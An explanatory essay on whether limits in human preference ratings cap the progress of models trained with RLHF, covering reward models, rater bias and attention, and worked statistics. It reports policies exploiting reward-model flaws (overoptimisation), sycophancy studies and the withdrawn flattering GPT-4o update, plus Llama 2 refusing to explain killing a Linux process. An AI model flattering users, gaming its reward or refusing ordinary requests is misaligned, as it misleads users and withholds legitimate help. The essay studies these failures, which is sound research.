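# Whether a ceiling in human preference ratings would limit the progress of models trained on them

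## How are models trained on human ratings, and what would a ceiling be?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, where people could recognise good behaviour but could not define it with a formula. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now a standard stage in building chat assistants. People repeatedly read two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, and each of these records is called a preference rating.

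This kind of training uses human ratings as its main measure of quality, so the model might stop improving at a level set by the people who rate it. Raters may not notice that an answer is better, may dislike it, or may outvote the few who recognise its quality. Whether any of this limits the model depends on how training uses the ratings.

### One prompt through the whole procedure

A language model trained only on internet text does little except continue the text it is given. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model added George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and fragments of web pages. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it replies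 like an assistant. RLHF starts from the resulting model.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because people find it far easier to judge between two answers than to write a good one. In *Lecture 2*, part of a course based on the book, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater prefers A. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online book, describes forms on which raters mark a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to a choice between the two answers before training. Each resulting record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer may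 still be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

People cannot rate every answer that the model will produce during training, so the developer builds a stand-in, the reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score r, instead of predicting words. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the ratings. It turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

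P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the ratings that people actually gave as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

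If A and B start with equal scores and the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.69. The loss would be 0.13 if A were ahead by 2 and 2.13 if B were ahead by 2, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Suppose four raters see the pair and three of them choose A. No gap fits all four ratings perfectly, but the average loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1, where the formula gives a 75% chance that a rater chooses A. A single rating doesn't record the size of the gap, which comes from how often raters disagree.

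All of this assumes that one number per answer can represent everyone's preferences. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which would justify such a number, requires consistent preferences, whereas raters' preferences change over time, depend on framing and can even be circular. Developers use the formula anyway because it worked in early systems.

With a reward model in place, the developer can train at scale. The model under training, the policy, produces fresh answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this loop tends to find answers that score well through flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,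 a survey for statisticians, the policy π should maximise

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A developer estimates it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the starting model, on a log scale. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

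π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model produces the two sky answers equally often and A's reward is log 3 higher than B's, the best policy produces A three times as often as B at β = 1, nine times as often at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 times as often at β = 0.1. An answer that the starting model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. With the reward model and β fixed, the policy has a definite end point, where measured quality levels off even if the raters could have judged answers far better than those it produces.

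In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that some 2026 recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. He connects the penalty's shrinking role with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as tests and are harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy to rewrite scores as ratios of probabilities, then trains with the Bradley–Terry loss. A limit in the ratings themselves would also apply to DPO.

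Developers also repeat the cycle by collecting new ratings on the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such stages of data collection, according to Lambert.

### A scale with no top

Public leaderboards apply the same arithmetic to whole models. On Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, each comparison counts as a game, and the resulting scores use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of d Elo points corresponds to a win rate of

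1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units: one unit of score is about 174 Elo points.

| Lead in Elo points | Gap in Bradley–Terry score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 99% |

The formula sets no upper limit on scores. Only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every model changes none of them. If each new model beats its predecessor 64% of the time, scores rise by 100 points per generation. After ten generations of such gains, the newest model should beat the oldest in 99.7% of comparisons, and the next model could still gain another 100 points.

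Leaderboard scores therefore have no upper limit. But if raters stop preferring the newer model, its win rate falls to 50% and its lead to zero. A 50% win rate means that the raters as a group have no preference. This can happen because each of them is guessing, or because half firmly prefer one model and half the other.

### Plateau and ceiling

Let Q(n) be the true quality of a policy after n ratings. If measured quality hardly changes between, say, 100,000 and 200,000 ratings, we have observed a plateau over that range. A ceiling is a level C that Q(n) never exceeds for any n, however many rounds of training follow.

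If a model's quality keeps improving towards a ceiling, its curve must eventually flatten. But flattening does not prove that there is a ceiling, because a curve may flatten for reasons that another training run would remove: a strong KL penalty, a small reward model, prompts too easy to separate good answers from adequate ones, or a test on which the model already scores close to full marks.

A ceiling is also a property of the training signal, not the model. Ratings from specialists might have a higher ceiling than ratings from crowd workers, and a model that has stopped improving on either might improve again with verifiable rewards. Locating a ceiling requires a measure of quality other than the ratings, because if the same people supply the training ratings and judge the resulting model, the evaluation measures only their approval.

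### Four causes of the same curve

Raters may be unable to tell which answer is better. For example, if one of two long proofs has an error on its fourth page and raters stop reading on the second, their choices split evenly. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it gives both proofs the same score, so the policy update doesn't favor the correct one. In such cases, the win rate is near 50% on pairs that an independent check, such as an answer key, ranks clearly, and a rater who sees the same pair twice chooses differently about half the time.

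A ceiling of this kind exists only if the preference vanishes, which means the rate is exactly 50%. A faint preference still allows progress, but makes it slow and expensive because it takes many ratings to detect. About 2,400 independent ratings are enough to distinguish a 52% rate from chance at the usual 95% level, and a 51% rate takes about 9,600.

Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. Lambert lists known biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's own views. When raters share such a bias, win rates are well away from 50% and raters agree, but the independent check contradicts their preference. Collecting more ratings then measures the biased preference more precisely without correcting it.

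Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. The training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Users preferred the update in side-by-side trials, although expert testers said it "felt off". The episode is good evidence that the mechanism operates in practice, but weak evidence for a ceiling, since OpenAI recognised the fault quickly.

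Pooling the ratings may discard what only some raters notice. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters notice a factual error in answer A and all choose B, while the other 80 judge by style and prefer A 65% of the time. B gets 20 votes from the first group and 28 from the second, 48 in all. The standard reward model fits one set of underlying scores for all raters, so it scores A slightly higher despite the error.

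An analyst who separated the raters would find firm, opposite preferences behind that 48%, but would need data on who the raters are. Liu and colleagues single out PRISM, a public dataset that records the backgrounds of 1,500 participants from 75 countries alongside their ratings of 21 models, whereas in other datasets, variation between people is treated as noise.

The reward model can also fail before the raters reach their limit. It was trained on answers from an earlier policy, and as training proceeds the policy produces answers increasingly unlike them. Liu and colleagues stress that accurate predictions on the old answers don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones. The reward model's scores then keep rising while new ratings from the same people level off or fall, which is called overoptimisation. These raters can still choose correctly between the newest answers and better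 ones, and collecting new ratings or using a larger reward model raises the plateau.

The reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models usually peak at 60–75% accuracy on ratings held back from training. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a reward model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with only 70% of the ratings. The shortfall from 100% therefore reflects both the reward model's mistakes and the raters' disagreements, and the paper calls for research into the true upper bounds for different kinds of preference data.

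### Where the worry came from

Lambert and Calandra's "The Alignment Ceiling" was early in using the word "ceiling" for this kind of training, but it is about objective mismatch and does not argue that raters set a limit. Objective mismatch is a term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its environment and then uses the predictions to act, but better predictions may not lead to better actions. Lambert and Calandra say RLHF developers assume that a rising reward score means an improving model, although the reward model, the policy and the final evaluations can each change without the others. One of their examples is the chat version of Llama 2, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program).

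Their "ceiling" is a gap between reward scores and real performance, and they mostly propose technical remedies: better tests of reward models, combinations of several reward models, and repeated rounds of training. Terms also vary between papers. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) use "objective mismatch" for the gap between predicting the next word and serving a user's purpose, which they present RLHF as a way to solve. In 2025, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton bluntly stated a separate worry, that the raters themselves are the limit.

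## Can a model become better than the people who rate it?

A model that learns by copying people's answers is unlikely to become better than those people. Silver and Sutton worry that raters also hold a model back, but rating takes less skill than writing. Many listeners can tell which of two singers is in tune, though few of them can sing as well as the better one. Similarly, someone who could not have written a good answer may still recognise it beside a worse one.

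Suppose a model starts out writing exactly as well as its raters. Its answers vary in quality along a bell curve, and raters shown two of them pick the better one 60% of the time. The better of two random answers lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the worse lies 0.56 below it. The chosen answers therefore average

0.6 × 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.11

standard deviations above the mean. If training moves the model's average up to that level and its new answers vary as much as the old ones, the next round adds another 0.11. After ten rounds, the model's average answer is better than about 87% of what the raters would write.

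This calculation doesn't depend on how well the raters can write. The model keeps improving as long as its answers differ in quality and raters pick the better one more than half the time. The second condition is more doubtful, because differences may become harder to see as answers improve.

### Robots, games and Reddit posts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers did not give the learning program the task's true score and used it only to measure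 the result.

On eight simulated robot tasks, a policy trained on 700 ratings from contractors performed nearly as well as one that learned directly from the true score. The researchers also replaced the contractors with software that always chose the higher-scoring clip. Depending on the task, human ratings were between half and fully as efficient as these error-free ones. On one task the human ratings worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

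Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human ratings for each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a program trained on the game's score had trouble learning to overtake because it relied on random exploration. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their ratings outscored that program. In Qbert, the policy trained on human ratings never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no score, using 900 of their own ratings made in under an hour.

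People can therefore teach behaviour that they could not easily demonstrate. The researchers did not compare the policies with the contractors, so the experiments don't show which played better. Each result with human ratings comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were easy to judge from a two-second clip.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, drawing on about 65,000 ratings of pairs of summaries. The people who wrote the posts had also written short summaries of them. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to these human ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries, the figure was only 43%.

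Part of the success came from writing longer summaries, but raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after adjustment for length. They gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 45% of this model's summaries and 23% of the human ones.

The human writers in this comparison were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, not the trained raters, and some may have put in little effort. Human-written summaries can be easy to beat. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same project's raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. But in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which used a different set of human summaries, evaluators preferred summaries by InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI had developed with RLHF, to the human ones only 35% of the time.

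In a stricter test, researchers would pay the raters to write their own answers, give them enough time to do it well, and ask other people to compare these with the model's answers without knowing which were which. Stiennon and colleagues say that cost prevented them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations, so they could not compare RLHF with training a model to imitate careful writing.

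Meta's Llama 2 is a later example. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), its developers attributed the gains from RLHF to a better "synergy" between people and models in producing the data. The survey adds that annotators can judge answers that are better than any they could write, so training can explore beyond what people can demonstrate. The developers call their annotators' work "key to improving tuned model performance" in the acknowledgements of *Llama 2* (2023). These remarks plausibly explain why ratings helped, but they are not a measured comparison of the annotators' writing with the model's.

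### What averaging removes

A rater who is right 60% of the time is a poor judge, but many such raters together make a good one. If n raters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85% and a majority of 101 about 98%. For any p above 50%, the figure approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

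A reward model can gain from averaging even if each pair has only one rating. It learns patterns that hold across thousands of pairs, and random mistakes on similar pairs tend to cancel. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single rating per pair because they wanted as many rated pairs as possible. They found that removing workers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence ratings were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

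Their data also allow a rough check of whether errors were independent. On pairs that several people had rated, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. The researchers made mistakes too, and on one set of pairs they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If raters and researchers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently, any two of them would agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%. The observed 77% is close, so much of the disagreement looks like random error. But the check cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers share, because it counts these as agreement.

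Raters' errors are not independent when something pushes many of them the same way on the same pair. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the worse answer has some attractive feature. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 raters is right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its overall accuracy levels off at about 75%.

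Some consistent differences between raters do less harm. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the seven-point marks that 15 raters gave to news summaries in OpenAI's study, and found that some raters were consistently harsher than others. In the raw averages, two models trained by imitation scored higher than two RLHF models. After a statistical correction for these differences between raters, the RLHF models ranked above every other system and the human references. This new ranking is uncertain because the correction had to be fitted to each system separately. The problem largely disappears in side-by-side comparisons, since a harsh rater who takes a point off both answers still prefers the same one.

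### What close answers cost

Even independent raters become expensive when answers are close. Let p be the true share of raters who prefer the better answer, and let the margin δ be p − 0.5. A standard test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real preference 80% of the time needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ²

comparisons. This comes to about 200 for a true preference of 60%, 800 for 55% and 20,000 for 51%. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The 9,600 ratings mentioned earlier for a 51% preference would detect it only about half the time.

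A developer doesn't need to collect hundreds of new ratings for every prompt. If raters prefer answers that define their terms 55% of the time, 800 ratings, each on a different prompt, can reveal the preference, and a reward model may then apply it to prompts that nobody has rated. The total number of ratings needed depends on how many such subtle distinctions the model has yet to learn.

Developers can also avoid some close comparisons by comparing models that are several updates apart. If each of ten successive updates produces a model that beats its predecessor 51% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the last model beats the original 60% of the time. With about 200 comparisons between these two models, a developer can confirm that the updates helped overall, but can't identify which ones did.

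*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined the margins in several public collections of ratings. It requires a 90% chance of detection, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.63. On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. The median margin was 32 percentage points, or an 82% win rate, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. In six of the 34 pairs, the win rate was within ten points of even, and a typical one of these would need about 500 votes.

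Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, which is a stronger claim than the Arena figures support. Near-ties made up 14% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of ratings of generated images, and 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before voting. The 41% is a rough estimate because Lee included pairs with as few as ten votes, and with ten votes, two equally good models would fall outside the near-tie range about a third of the time.

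Selection also affects the Arena figures because, as Lee notes, pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. The answers in a training pair may also be closer in quality than answers from two different models, because raters often compare two answers from the same policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when the best raters judged the easiest comparisons, and about 65% of the time when the weakest raters compared two summaries from a single RLHF-trained policy. Their reward models' accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the number of ratings from 8,000 to 64,000.

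Choosing prompts cleverly has limited benefit. Lee proves that if a preference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the ratings does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. Concentrating the ratings helps only when a few kinds of prompt account for much of the difference. Using a fixed set of questions helps somewhat. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, results varied about a third less from one prompt to another than on Arena.

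### Close answers and hidden differences

Raters may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both cases with one formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in quality that raters would find if they studied both answers carefully. β, which cannot be negative, measures how much this difference affects their choice at their actual level of attention. η stands for tendencies unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first answer. When η = 0 and β = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

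Suppose that Δ = 2, which is a large difference, and that η = 0. The table applies the 80%-power formula above.

| Attention β | Raters who choose the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 37 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 790 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 78,000 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

A pair with Δ = 0.2 and full attention would also produce a 55% preference. An analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone, because the ratings depend only on the product of β and Δ. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in quality, so it rewards the policy only slightly more for the better answer.

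For small values of β, doubling attention cuts the number of comparisons needed to about a quarter, so a few careful raters can be more useful than many hurried ones. Researchers in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons, and between 65% and 80% of the time otherwise. Many of their disagreements may therefore have arisen because one of them missed a detail, although discussion can also lead people to agree on a mistake.

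Differences in how much attention raters pay to each pair can mislead a reward model, even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because B's advantage over C is easy to see. If all three pairs occur equally often in the data, a fitted Bradley–Terry model scores B about 0.12 higher than A. More ratings in the same proportions would not change this. The majority correctly prefers A in both of its comparisons, so the error comes from reducing the raters' choices to one score per answer.

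Xing looked for signs of this distortion in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. If each model had a single score, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes did not fit this pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention could explain the gap, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from people with different tastes or on different prompts could too. The effect was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

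A second dataset, from a study of perception, shows more directly how individual raters differ. Twenty-five people made nearly 32,000 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. Responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing suggests that developers record how long raters take, since a choice alone reveals almost nothing about the size of a difference. But both bars were in plain view, and a rater who never notices a false claim might decide quickly, so the experiment does not show that timing would expose hidden errors.

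If nothing else influences the raters, progress takes more and more ratings but remains possible as long as β is above zero, and it reaches a ceiling only when β is exactly zero. Raters who stop reading the long proof before its error have a β of zero for that pair.

Other influences on raters can create a ceiling sooner. Suppose the difference in quality adds β · Δ = 0.2 to the log-odds that raters choose the better answer, while their liking for confident prose contributes η = −0.3. The log-odds become −0.1, so raters choose the better answer only 47.5% of the time. Developers can cancel a preference for the first answer by randomising the order, but this doesn't remove a preference for confident prose.

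A shared influence on the ratings can also make weak preferences impossible to confirm. Lee uses a standard formula in which n judgements, every two of which have a correlation ρ, are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. A correlation of only 0.001 limits any number of judgements to the value of 1,000 independent ones, while Lee's test needs 1,051 to detect a 55% preference. Lee found almost no effect of correlation in the Arena data, but the check looked only at votes on the same prompt. Over 99.9% of prompts appeared just once for a given pair of models, so it could hardly have found a tendency that raters share across prompts.

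If raters' errors are independent, their limited discernment makes further progress more expensive but doesn't stop it, although progress will still plateau if the developer can no longer afford enough ratings. Shared biases probably cause true ceilings more often than differences that raters miss entirely, because a bias can outweigh differences that raters still notice. A model may already write much better than its raters by the time it reaches such a ceiling.

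### When people's reactions are the goal

For some tasks, the goal is the raters' reaction itself, so there is no hidden quality for them to miss. If a developer wants a model to make people laugh, the audience only has to laugh and doesn't need to know how to write jokes. The same is true of persuading people or holding their attention. A model trained on such reactions can become better than everyone who supplied them, as a comedian can be funnier than anyone in the audience. If no change to the jokes would make the audience laugh more, the model has reached the best possible result with that audience, even if a critic would disagree.

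The rating must record the reaction the developer cares about. A reader can pick the more convincing of two essays without changing their mind, and a reader who does change their mind may change it back within a week. Training on the immediate choice can therefore make essays seem more convincing without making them better at changing readers' minds.

Measuring the real outcome is possible but often expensive. A charity would need to test each version of an appeal on about 15,000 people to detect an increase from 10% to 11% in the share who donate, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

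Stiennon and colleagues warned in 2020 that people could use human feedback to make models more persuasive and to manipulate others' beliefs. If a model trained on records of whose minds changed became more persuasive than human experts, this would be evidence that people's reactions can take a model past experts, unless the model had learned to persuade from its training text or won because it had more facts available.

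## What happens when raters prefer the worse answer?

Independent mistakes average out only if raters choose the better answer more than half the time. If they choose it less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to pick the worse answer. Suppose each rater chooses the better answer 45% of the time because the worse one sounds more confident. A majority of 11 such raters is right about 37% of the time, a majority of 101 about 16%, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1%.

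Training can greatly amplify raters' slight preference for the worse answer. If raters choose the better answer 45% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score of log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 relative to the worse one. If the starting model produces the two answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the worse one 7.4 times as often as the better one, or 88% of the time.

A bias that raters share doesn't stop all progress. If raters prefer confident prose, this does no harm on pairs where the more accurate answer is also the more confident one, so the model can still learn from them. The bias lowers quality where confidence and accuracy conflict, because training then moves the model towards the answers raters like best, and the quality of those answers is the ceiling.

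### Judging an action before its result

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 preprint of a book chapter, Silver and Sutton object to training models on prejudgement, in which experts rate an action before anyone knows its consequences. An expert might rate a model's health advice, its teaching or an experiment it proposes without seeing the results. Silver and Sutton write that relying on such ratings "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the model cannot discover better strategies that its raters undervalue. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results.

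The claim about undervalued strategies is hard to dispute. If raters prefer a familiar strategy to a better new one, training makes the new one rarer. But the essay also makes the much broader claim that agents trained in this human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which does not follow. Ratings are limited by what raters can recognise, which may include a good deal that no one yet knows. For example, a mathematician can recognise a short, correct proof that nobody had found before. Silver has kept to the broader view. He told WIRED in April 2026 that large language models are fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data, according to rustj's blog post *The Shape of the Ask*.

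A famous move in the board game Go shows how people can undervalue a good strategy. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by a DeepMind team that Silver led, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it placed a stone higher on the board than convention recommended. Some professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play, trained on records of people's games, estimated the chance that a person would choose it at about 1 in 10,000.

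A Go program trained on professionals' ratings of single moves could learn a rare move if the raters preferred it often enough. Suppose the starting policy plays the move once in 10,000 times and β = 0.1. The best policy would play it half the time if its score were 0.92 above the alternatives, which would require raters to prefer it 72% of the time. If they preferred it only 20% of the time, its score would be 1.39 below the alternatives, and the best policy would play it about a million times less often than the starting policy does.

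Raters who see the result before judging can do much better. Suppose the unusual move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A rater watches one game continued from each move and prefers whichever game ended in a win. The unusual move wins while the ordinary one loses in 27.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.5), and the reverse happens in 22.5% (0.45 × 0.5). In the other half, both games end the same way and the rater learns nothing. When the results differ, the rater picks the better move 55% of the time, without needing to understand it. Detecting the difference would take about 1,600 pairs of games, of which about 800 would have different results.

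Experts can misjudge a strong move at first sight, as they did with AlphaGo's move 37, but professionals came to admire that move once they had studied the game. A developer could therefore benefit from giving raters more time or showing them the next several moves, even without a final score. Move 37 is not evidence that a Go program trained on ratings would have stalled, because AlphaGo did not learn from raters.

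Outside games, the result may arrive too late to be useful in training, or may depend on many things besides the answer. A patient who follows advice on blood pressure may need years to find out whether it worked, and even then cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Silver and Sutton reply that people can report more immediate consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, and that report should be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

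Their list of grounded signals also includes "likes", alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption. A like records a reaction to something that has happened, but a person who likes a piece of advice has usually only read it and doesn't yet know whether it works. Collecting reactions after the answer therefore removes prejudgement only if the consequence that matters has already occurred.

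### Agreement and confidence

The best-documented error that raters share is a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label the features of answers in about 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. They estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices, and agreement with the user's stated views was one of the strongest predictors. Raters also tended to reward truthfulness, which sometimes conflicted with their preference for agreement.

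The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions from users who held common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored an answer that endorsed the misconception higher than one that simply contradicted it. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the flattering one, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also sometimes preferred the flattering answer, and did so more often on harder misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a dislike of blunt or unexplained corrections, which better-written truthful answers would overcome.

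If agreeable answers score slightly higher on average, RLHF can make a model much more agreeable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which RLHF makes a model more agreeable if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief tend to receive higher reward scores than its other answers. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and the reward model scores these 0.2 higher than the rest, with no other differences. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy endorses the mistake 76% of the time.

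Raters can also err because confident writing makes mistakes harder to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write more or less assertively, asked crowdworkers to rate the answers and mark any errors, and compared these marks with those of more careful annotators. The crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy when rating overall quality.

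In Xing's formula from the previous section, agreement with the user adds to η, the part of a choice unrelated to quality. Assertive writing may also add to η, but it lowers β, the attention raters give to the real difference in quality. The effect on β is easier to remedy, because a developer can give raters a list of claims to check or a reference answer, and they may then notice the error. The effect of agreement is harder to remedy because a rater who knows that an answer is flattering may still enjoy it.

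Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described a reward model as "just a vibe check" that predicts what looks good to people (quoted in Willison, 2024). He contrasted this with Go, where the program is rewarded for winning.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering. On 29 April, it attributed the flattery to focusing on short-term feedback and taking too little account of how people's use of the model changes over time. On 2 May, it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

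The second account is consistent with an error shared by raters, but it also shows that another training signal can limit such an error. Before the release, OpenAI had no separate test for flattery and gave more weight to favourable user trials than to its expert testers' unease.

The same pattern appears outside flattery. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human ratings can raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers correct more often.

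### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters' preferences may also be less settled than their recorded choices suggest. In a typical experiment on choice blindness, a person picks one of two photographs and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. The person often fails to notice the swap and even explains why they chose the photograph they were handed.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the idea to RLHF in three experiments. Annotators did not detect that their recorded preferences had been swapped. Language models used as judges relied on superficial cues instead of checking their own earlier choices, so replacing people with models would not easily solve the problem. Reward models trained on the unstable labels picked up the instability, but standard performance measures did not visibly change.

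Unstable choices do not in themselves create a ceiling. Suppose 70% of raters would choose the better answer after proper thought, but 30% of all recorded choices are no better than a coin toss. The better answer then wins

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%

of the time. The developer needs about twice as many ratings as before, but the preference still points the right way. Random choices can weaken it almost to nothing and cannot reverse it. Swapped records can reverse it, but only if more than half of them are swapped.

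Inconsistent ratings do more damage if the errors tend to go in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured inconsistency in two public datasets where the same person had scored nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 models, and 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

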